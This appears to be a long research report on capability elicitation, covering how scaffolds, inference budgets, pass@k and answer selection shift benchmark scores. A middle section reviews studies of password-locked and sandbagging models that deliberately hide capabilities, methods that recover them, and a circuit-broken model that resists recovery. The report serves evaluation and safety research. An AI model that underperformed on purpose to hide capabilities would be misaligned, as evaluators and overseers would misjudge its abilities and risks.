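On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On SWE-bench Pro, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. Claude Code showed no advantage with the same model in METR's test, but that test used different tasks and compared Claude Code with a different scaffold.

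Many of the large effects seem to arise when one scaffold withholds something the model needs. The Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, for example, withholds the model's reasoning. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports a milder example from a test of whether models follow banking conduct rules. The small model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly on a scaffold with a reviewer (first of four models), but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy (last of the four). Averaged over all four models, the five scaffolds scored between 87.3% and 92.1%, and for one model the scaffold made no detectable difference.

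Adding more parts to an adequate scaffold seems to achieve much less. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) concludes that complexity does not predict how well a scaffold works. It cites results in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% with OpenHands, a far more elaborate system. METR's comparison fits this pattern, since even ReAct let the model act, see the results and continue for millions of tokens.

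A scaffold can also suit one model better than another because developers train their models differently. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, so a scaffold that discards it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model without that training might lose fewer points with the same scaffold.

Some of the reported differences between scaffolds are partly noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate on tau-bench ranged from 40% to 66.7% across four scaffolds. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so the best and worst scaffolds differ by four tasks. The finding that ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models tested is more convincing than the size of any one difference.

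### Why the scaffold's share has no single value

It is tempting to ask how much of an improvement came from the new model and how much from the new scaffold. Suppose that two models have these scores:

| | First scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 |

A company that moves from model A on the first scaffold to model B on the second gains 15 points. If it changes the scaffold first, the score rises from 50 to 70 and then falls to 65 with the new model, so the scaffold seems to have added 20 points and the new model to have taken away 5. If it changes the model first, the score rises from 50 to 60 and then to 65 with the new scaffold, so the model seems to have added 10 points and the scaffold 5.

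Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the second scaffold adds 20 points to model A's score but only 5 to model B's, a difference known as an interaction. They would agree only if the scaffold added the same number of points to both. Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for the scaffold and 2.5 for the model, but this is only a convention for dividing the interaction.

In Starace's results, excluding the lost runs, switching from Opus on ReAct to Gemini on planner-actor-rater raises the Level 2 score by 19.4 points, from 55.8% to 75.2%. How much of that gain is attributed to the scaffold depends on which is changed first. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 27.9 points and the change of model then subtracts 8.5. If the model changes first, it adds 13.6 points and the change of scaffold then adds 5.8.

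Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness takes four scores, one for each of two models under each of two harnesses, and many public comparisons lack one of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, obtained with the Provider Adapter harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the Standard one. Changing the model first adds 54.9 points, and then changing the harness adds 37.2. Calculating the effects with the harness changed first requires Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't be used for this because it comes from the public set.

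Statistical methods don't remove the problem. Dan and colleagues calculate that the choice of task explains 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But they tested three strong models on three adequate scaffolds, and the scaffold's share would probably have been much higher if one scaffold had discarded the model's memory. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs from a public leaderboard with a wider mix of scaffolds, and could not tell whether differences between models or between scaffolds were larger.

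### Standard or model-specific scaffolds

A standard scaffold gives every model the same tools and memory, which seems the fair way to compare models. Epoch AI recommends comparing them with one such as mini-SWE-agent. Fitting a scaffold to each model makes comparisons harder and may tune the scaffold to the benchmark. But Epoch AI thinks evaluators need to use leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do.

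OpenAI objects that a plain scaffold isn't neutral, because if it discards reasoning that a model normally keeps, it tests the model under conditions that users never encounter. This argument is strong when the score is meant to predict performance in a product. But preserving that reasoning makes the evaluator depend on features that the developer designed and whose workings the evaluator can't fully see. ARC Prize, for example, has no access to the reasoning that OpenAI's interface preserves. It now reports results from both harnesses, labelled separately, and still uses the Standard one to compare companies.

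*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey, notes that Anthropic's own score for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified is about 3 points above the result with OpenHands, and that Google's own score for Gemini 3 Pro is 2 points above. The survey attributes such differences to scaffold decisions, which it says include using extra computation and choosing the best of several candidate solutions. These could equally count as a larger inference budget, so the difference is weak evidence about the quality of the developers' scaffolds.

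One standard scaffold may not be enough even for comparing models. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely rankings of the same models would agree between two scaffolds, where 1 means perfect agreement. They estimated 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark based on scientific code, but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from near zero to 0.58, partly because that benchmark had only two scaffolds.

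More tasks do little to solve this. Let V be the variance of the models' true average abilities and W the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. With n scaffolds and unlimited tasks, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

V / (V + W/n).

If W is one and a half times V, the limit is 0.4 with one scaffold and 0.67 with three. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks to the actual benchmarks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10, and for Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. A second or third scaffold is therefore often a better use of money than a longer test. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether a score is fragile.

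When an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous capability, the relevant score is the highest one the model gets with any available scaffold. This includes scaffolds that suit only that model, because the evaluator doesn't need to rank models fairly.

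## How the inference budget changes a score

An evaluator who keeps the model, prompt and scaffold fixed can still raise the score by using more computation. The evaluator can lengthen a single attempt by letting the model reason for longer before each action or take more actions, with compaction to keep a long history within its context limit. The evaluator can also let the model resubmit after a wrong answer, with or without telling it that the answer was wrong. Or the evaluator can run several separate attempts in parallel, but then a person or an automated method has to choose among the answers.

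### What pass@k assumes

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The model in the earlier example has a 30% chance of success per attempt, so its chance of failing five times in a row is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, which gives the pass@5 of 83%.

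An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low a value on average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard estimator, which works out how many of the possible sets of k attempts contain a success. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

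where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three successes in ten attempts, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 92%. That is a rough figure for a single task, but the errors average out over many tasks.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average. Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula gives too high a value unless all tasks are equally hard for the model. Three benchmarks on which a model averages 30% per attempt can have very different values of pass@5:

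| How the 30% average arises | pass@5 |
|---|---|
| The model has a 30% chance on every task | 83% |
| It has a 60% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest | 49% |
| It always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 30% |

In the last two rows, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that such correlation can only lower pass@k below the value given by the simple formula. In the logs they analysed, nearly all of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between tasks, and separate attempts at one task were close to independent. Resubmissions within one run are less likely to be independent, because the model can see its earlier answers and often repeats them.

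Correlation also limits how much precision extra attempts add to an average score. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, n attempts give as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the middle row of the table, ρ is 0.43, so five attempts per task are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and unlimited attempts to only 2.3. Adding tasks would improve the precision much further.

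### Choosing among the answers

A user usually needs a single answer, however high pass@k is. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as pass@k minus the success rate after selecting one answer. The gap is zero if a perfect checker is available. A proof assistant is nearly a perfect checker for formal proofs, but a software test suite may pass some wrong solutions.

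Without a checker, the simplest way to choose among several attempts is to take the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. With more attempts, pass@k approaches 100%, but the chance that the vote picks the right answer approaches zero, which is worse than the 30% chance from a single attempt. If the most common wrong answer came up only 20% of the time, the vote would almost always be right with enough attempts. Bay and Yearick therefore argue that voting accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, and that the vote settles within a few dozen attempts.

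Another model can check the answers instead, but it will make mistakes. Suppose the success rate is again 30%, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the system submits the first answer that the checker accepts, each attempt has a 27% chance of yielding a right answer that is accepted and a 14% chance of yielding a wrong one that is accepted. Five attempts give a success rate of 61%, compared with a pass@5 of 83%, and more attempts can't raise it above 27/41, or 66%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the general pattern, in which the checker's false acceptances hardly matter at small budgets but limit the success rate at large ones.

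A checker may do no better than a majority vote. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) tested models on planning workflows and found that a checker allowed to overrule the majority overturned too many correct answers. The best rule for limiting the checker to close votes raised the number of correct cases from 1,141 to 1,145, but this gain disappeared when the cutoff was chosen using runs other than those being scored.

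### Where larger budgets raised scores

The inference-compute study by McFadyen and colleagues is the broadest test of these methods on recent models. They ran three versions of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, all with the same plain ReAct scaffold. Each run was limited to 999 submitted answers and 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. A run also ended if the model kept submitting equivalent answers. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), while in the rest it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

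FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and TerminalBench contains tasks to be done on a computer's command line. Gains in this table are in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from ten short runs over one long run |
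|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 |

The gains overlap, so they can't be added together. A longer run, for example, also leaves more room to resubmit.

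The larger budget helped most on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, though the gain varied widely between models on both. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is also uncertain because the study used only 12 problems, so it amounts to about one and a half problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, but their usual budgets were already large.

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether scores were still rising at the largest budget, counting a curve as flat if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that lenient standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in an earlier set of short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within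 the usual 16,000 tokens.

A small fixed budget can understate progress between generations. Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budget on every benchmark except HealthBench, which showed almost no trend. Most of the improvement came from solving new tasks and solving the same tasks more reliably. Published scores often don't account for this, since 69% of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

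The last column of the table compares one long run with ten short runs that each get a tenth of the tokens. Short runs are enough for questions that need no tools, such as those in Humanity's Last Exam. For longer tasks, a tenth of the budget may not be enough to finish. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench is probably too high. A small, older model graded the answers, and on about a third of submissions its scores differed from those of two stronger graders by more than 0.20, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten runs scores above a cutoff, and the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be one that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are about as often too high as too low, but this applies to averages,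 not to pass@10. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, so that result is much more reliable.

McFadyen and colleagues call their lower bound "conservative" because they did not try more elaborate ways to search or to check answers. They also used only one scaffold. But they counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, but that can only be true of the last submission, since first submissions scored 12.7 points lower. The results are a lower bound for someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but a user who can't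 may get worse results than the scores suggest.

### Budgets that agents leave unspent

A larger allowance helps only if the model uses it. In June 2026, researchers tested how to make agents (models that work through a task in many steps) use more of their budget. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt that made a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write poems that a judge would score highly. The judge was also Opus 4.6, and the agent had to discover its preferences. The agent could ask for scores on sample poems, up to a limit of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and revise its prompt after each batch. With a higher limit, agents asked for more scores but used a smaller share of the limit.

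The researchers then told the agent that a near-perfect prompt existed and gave it general advice on how to search. They also set up the software to start a fresh copy of the agent whenever it submitted its work, giving the new copy the saved files and a summary from the previous one. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final result at every limit.

The added instructions did not make agents ask for more scores. At the highest limit, agents with the instructions used slightly fewer scores but about 1.3 times as many tokens, and got better results from each score. Handoffs made agents continue for longer. Handoffs helped even at the limit of 1,000 scores, where agents already used nearly all of them, because each new copy spent more tokens analysing the results. Frequent compaction had a similar effect, so the benefit may have come from a shorter history.

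Simply forcing agents to continue worked badly. When the software withheld the final evaluation until an agent had used 95% of its scores, agents used the rest on large batches of poems from prompts they had already tried. In another version, the software answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually replied that it had run out of useful improvements, and on average these runs had more than half their scores unused.

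This is good evidence that an agent's default behaviour can leave a large gap, but the doubling may not carry over to other work. All the tasks involved pleasing one of five hidden judges of poetry. The budget limited the number of scores from the judge, not the number of tokens, so the better setup also cost more to run. The prompt also told the agent that a near-perfect solution existed, which someone with a real problem often doesn't know. For GPT-5.5, that information alone raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412 at a limit of 1,000 scores. A long instruction to try hard did not help, and neither did a scaffold in which one agent managed several others.

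### The claim that benchmarks miss 82% of performance

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, claim a far larger gap. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and calculated how well a perfect selector would do. One version chooses a model for each question before seeing any answers, knowing every model's true chance of success. Another version runs every model and picks a correct answer whenever there is one.

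| | Average score | Average reduction in errors | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – | $0.17 |
| Perfect choice of model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| Perfect choice among one answer from each model | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Perfect choice among ten answers from each model | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The 82% is a reduction in errors, and the average score rises by only 12.8 points. It is also an average of the percentage reductions on each benchmark, which gives great weight to benchmarks that models had nearly solved. On one set of Python problems, a rise from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction. The average error rate falls from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%.

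The abstract presents both the 54% and the 82% as gains at matched cost, which is fair only for the 54%. Choosing one model per question costs less on average than using the best model throughout, but the procedure behind the 82% costs about 55 times as much as the best single model. Fowler and colleagues believe a more efficient procedure could achieve the same gain for much less, which is plausible because one could stop at the first correct answer. They do not test this, and they acknowledge that it would still need a checker that is free and never wrong.

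A perfect selector with 210 answers to choose from can also score well when the models are guessing. On GPQA-Diamond's four-option questions, just 21 random guesses would include the right letter 99.8% of the time. The selector's 100% on that benchmark is therefore almost no evidence of what the models know.

Fowler and colleagues are more careful about another source of inflation, which affects the 54%. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering some question correctly. After ten runs each, the luckiest model will have about eight correct answers, so a selector that goes by the observed results seems to achieve about 80% instead of 50%. To correct for this effect, known as the winner's curse, they calculate how the selector's apparent score falls as the number of runs per model grows, and extrapolate to unlimited runs. The correction lowers the average from 89.4% to 88.8%, with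 the largest change on BigCodeBench, from 53.6% to 49.1%. It is uncertain because, by their own analysis, the simple formula for this decline needs about 50 runs per model, and they had ten and used a more flexible curve.

The winner's curse can explain most of an apparent gain when the models are very similar. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one model that differed only in the random seed. They counted a geometry problem as covered if a copy had at least a 10% chance of solving it. Choosing the best copy for each problem seemed to raise coverage by 11.3 percentage points. Randomly reshuffling the recorded successes among the copies, which removes any real specialisation, still produced a gain of 9.6 points. The 21 models in the other study come from many companies and surely differ more than these copies do, so a larger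 share of their 54% is likely to be real.

Even a real gain is useful only if software can predict which model will succeed. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routers, which try to do this. Several, including OpenRouter's commercial router, did no better than always using the best single model, while a perfect selector would have done much better than any of them. Cakiroglu and colleagues also found no detectable gain from routers that chose among their five copies.

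The 82% compares the best single model with a team of 21 models, each allowed ten attempts, and a judge that makes no mistakes. It is not an elicitation gap, which would compare results from the same model. Once every model has had one attempt, the other nine attempts add only 3.5 points. But this doesn't show how much repeated attempts would help one model working alone, because the other 20 may already have solved the questions it would get right on a second or third try.

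## What further work on a fixed model reveals

The most direct way to look for untapped capability is to keep one model fixed and keep improving the prompts, scaffold, budget and light training around it. If a year of this work barely raises the score, the first evaluator probably missed little. If the score rises a lot, it helps to compare the rise with the gain from switching to the next model.

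### Early measurements

In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues estimated the cost and gain of each technique. The gains in this table are compute-equivalent, so a gain of 10 means the technique helped as much as training with ten times the compute would.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
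| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| An agent scaffold (LATS) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
| Further training on carefully cleaned technical text | about 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |

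Many of these estimates are lower bounds, because the published results often showed only that a model with the technique beat some larger model without it. The survey doesn't establish how much the techniques add when combined. Some of the gains are also no longer available. Asking a model to work step by step once helped as much as a ninefold increase in compute, but it adds very little to today's reasoning models, which do so without being asked.

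METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks, ranging from programming to questions requiring web searches. In a simple scaffold, the raw model solved 5%. The June 2023 version, which had OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), solved 30%. METR then added tools, rewrote the prompts, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

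METR found that OpenAI's post-training had helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work helped perhaps a third as much. It tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model that its developer has already trained competently to act as an agent, though METR still expected "substantial headroom".

Both parts of the comparison may be off. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so better prompting might have closed some of the 25-point gap without any training. It put most of its scaffolding effort into GPT-4 and largely reused that scaffold for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which probably exaggerates the difference between the two models. It also could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed training on examples but no more powerful methods.

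METR reported that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI's first reasoning models, could do, although neither did better than the best public model it had tested. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, whereas a lot of work on GPT-4 had produced a small gain. Many of the o1 models' remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended. How fast a score is still rising when the evaluator stops seems at least as informative as the score itself.

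### Re-tests of recent models

When OpenAI re-tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's reasoning between moves almost tripled its score on the public games. Replacing Sol with GPT-6 Astra, while keeping the Standard harness, multiplied the score on the semi-private games by eight. The two sets of games differ, so the gains can only be compared roughly, but changing the model clearly helped more than keeping the reasoning.

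In Starace's GAIA results, by contrast, the scaffold mattered more than the model on the harder questions. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on the plain scaffold added only 3.5 points, while giving Sonnet a better scaffold added at least 10, enough to outscore Opus on the plain one.

Other re-tests found anything from no clear gain to a doubling. METR saw no clear gain when it moved two models into commercial scaffolds, while *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* reports a doubling in the poetry-prompt experiment.

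A newer idea is to have a strong model write the scaffold for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4-mini, which stayed fixed, and compared results with and without the scaffold on 3,900 items. Scaffolds improved when the stronger model reasoned for longer, with the largest improvement between low and medium effort. Useful techniques included using different procedures for different kinds of question, enforcing the answer format, and solving some problems with deterministic code. That last technique makes the result hard to treat as a measure of GPT-5.4-mini's own ability. If the stronger model wrote the code that works out the answer, much of the capability is the stronger model's, which fits the phrase "capability transfer" in the paper's subtitle.

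All these re-tests took place within months of the model's release. It would be more informative to give a two- or three-year-old model the best current scaffold and a round of current fine-tuning, and see how close it comes to its successors. Such tests seem rare, perhaps because few people have a reason to pay for them once a better model is on sale.

### Models with a deliberately hidden capability

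Since nobody knows the best score a real model could get, some researchers build models whose best score they do know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. Recovery is easy to express as a share of the gap:

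recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

The main technique tested was fine-tuning, which elicits capability in roughly the way a good prompt does. A prompt shows the model what kind of answer to give this time, while fine-tuning on a few good answers makes that kind of answer the default. If the model already has the skill, it should need very few examples.

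The models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a page of working. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one task could unlock another even when each had its own password.

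The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their hidden level, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew about Claude 3, since Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit the model's dangerous capabilities. Performance at explaining faults in code also fell well short of the ceiling, even with good demonstrations.

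They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever scores well. This requires a way to recognise a good answer, but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining faults. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model, which was imitating a model that was very poor at the subject, almost never produced a correct solution for training to strengthen.

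Later studies reproduced the main result on other models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) password-locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. (Recovery exceeds 100% when the fine-tuned model does better than the locked one with its password.) In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team hid capabilities and another looked for them. Training on a single correct demonstration fully elicited the hidden capabilities of every sandbagging model.

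Le and colleagues also matched fine-tuning without any training. They recorded the model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along it to its honest value. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in the eleven models, whereas adding random noise to the model, which takes less work, recovered at most 3%. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, tested on models of up to 70 billion parameters that had been told to answer wrongly. The researchers switched off the internal components whose connections to related components had weakened most, which recovered more performance than switching off random ones. Both methods start from a comparison with the same model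 behaving honestly, and an evaluator who could already get the model to behave honestly would have much less need of them.

The most important result here is that elicitation failed on a model that could still do the task. Hofstätter and colleagues had made a harder version of the locked model in *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by adding circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. When Le and colleagues rebuilt it, every technique they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered at most 19% of the gap. But with the password, the model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of the original's, and removing the added component brought back the ordinary lock, which they could open. An evaluator who tried the best-regarded techniques without the password would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

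Scoring too narrowly can make an elicitation method look more successful than it is. Le and colleagues tested the grafting method on Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken model. It seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they scored only the letter the model chose, but 35% when they also required coherent text.

It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary models. Researchers hid these capabilities on purpose, mostly by fine-tuning, and a little more fine-tuning may easily reverse that. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models that they locked from the start of training. These took two to four times as many examples to unlock, which is still not many. They also trained the strong behaviour directly before hiding it, so it was probably easier to recover than a skill that no one had ever drawn out. A real model might never happen to use such a skill during reinforcement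 learning. The recovery rates near 100% are therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning removes learned underperformance than that it reveals everything a model could do.

### When a failed attempt supports an upper bound

Suppose a company spends three months trying to get a model to help with a serious cyberattack, and fails. It would like to conclude that the model's users will fail too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what has to be true for that to follow. (Redwood Research is a non-profit that works on AI safety.)

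The testers stand in for the people who might misuse the model, so they must at least match those people in labour and skill. In the post's example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and each contractor is likely more skilled. But the same contractors wouldn't adequately represent a large, well-funded intelligence service. The test tasks must also resemble the real danger closely enough for the company to extrapolate from one to the other.

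If the company relies on fine-tuning, the training has to reward the model's best performance, and it may not. Human demonstrations may teach a model to work like a person when it would do better working another way. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research ability, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. The training tasks also have to cover whatever might cause the model to underperform. If a company has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, the model could still underperform on a test task unlike any of the training tasks. Results from the locked models support this worry, since demonstrations from an area outside the lock weren't very effective at unlocking them.

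The argument also requires the deployment to be stationary, meaning that the model and everything around it stay as they were during the test. This condition fails because people keep publishing better scaffolds and training methods. A company that runs the model on its own servers can deal with this by repeating the test every few months with the latest methods and adding restrictions if the result gets worse. Its testers should be able to keep up with a lone attacker, since they can read the same papers.

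This doesn't work for an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded it. Redwood Research argues that a developer probably can't find testers who match the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep improving the model for as long as people use it. The original claim would have to cover techniques invented after the test, so it becomes a forecast with a safety margin. The same is true of a closed model if someone steals it.

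### Eliciting a capability or teaching a new one

Almost any model could learn almost any task with enough further training, so a gain from training counts as unexploited capability only if the model already had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt may ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

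That definition is clear at the extremes, but it doesn't settle cases like GPT-4's rise from 5% to 30%. A much better prompt might have got 30% out of the raw model, or OpenAI's training might have taught it things about using tools that no prompt could have drawn out. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that accuracy can't distinguish the two, because training that draws out a hidden skill and training that teaches a missing one can start from the same score and end at the same score.

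They propose to measure how much information the model absorbs on the way. Before training on each example, record how surprised the model is by the right answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. Let ℓᵢ be this value for example i, and let L be the trained model's average surprise on new examples. For n examples, the excess description length is

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

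Suppose two models start by guessing on a test with four options per question, so each gives the right answer a probability of 25%, which is a surprise of 2 bits. Both end up answering perfectly, with a surprise of zero. If the first model gets everything right after one example, its EDL is 2 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its surprise averages about 1 bit per example and its EDL is about 1,000 bits. The first model almost certainly had the ability before it saw the example.

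Experiments suggest that real models do differ in this way. *Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level, and in many cases just a few bits from one example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited how many parameters training could change. Adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the raw model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred numbers seem too few to store a new skill, but they could easily switch on an existing one. Still, neither measure gives a sharp cutoff between elicitation and teaching, and Donoway and colleagues warn that a model that is only learning the answer format also improves quickly at first.

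Control experiments can sometimes show whether training restored a suppressed ability or taught it anew. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied models that stopped reasoning properly after a later round of training. It specified in advance that the ability would count as suppressed rather than lost if five small training updates closed three-quarters of the gap. Because training on mathematics might reteach mathematics, two of the models were also trained on ordinary chat replies that showed the form of reasoning with almost no mathematics. The paper concluded that the ability had only been suppressed. Without a control like this, a large gain after training is weak evidence of a hidden capability, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that such gains can raise false alarms.

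The line between bringing out a capability and creating one is least clear for reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what developers do after the original training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before this training and solved afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the model without this training solved all 29, which suggests that the training mainly brought out what was already there. But a model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. For someone who needs one reliable answer, going from 5% to nearly 100% amounts to a new capability. The paper also reports that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning, along with a much larger gain from better formatting.

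Some skills do seem to be missing altogether. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose original training included only error-free mathematical solutions, so it never learned to correct a mistake. Fine-tuning couldn't add this skill unless it went on for about as long as the original training. For an evaluator worried about misuse, the amount of training a skill requires may matter more than whether the skill counts as missing. Nearly anyone who can fine-tune the model can get a capability that one example unlocks, but a capability that takes a second training run is available only to those who could almost have built the model themselves.

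## What lab staff and outside engineers say about the size of the gap

Experiments on the gap cover only a few models and benchmarks. People who work with a model every day may know more about what it could still do, and staff at the company that trained it should know the most. Researchers could ask a few hundred of them how much better a given model would do on a given kind of task with the best elicitation they could manage.

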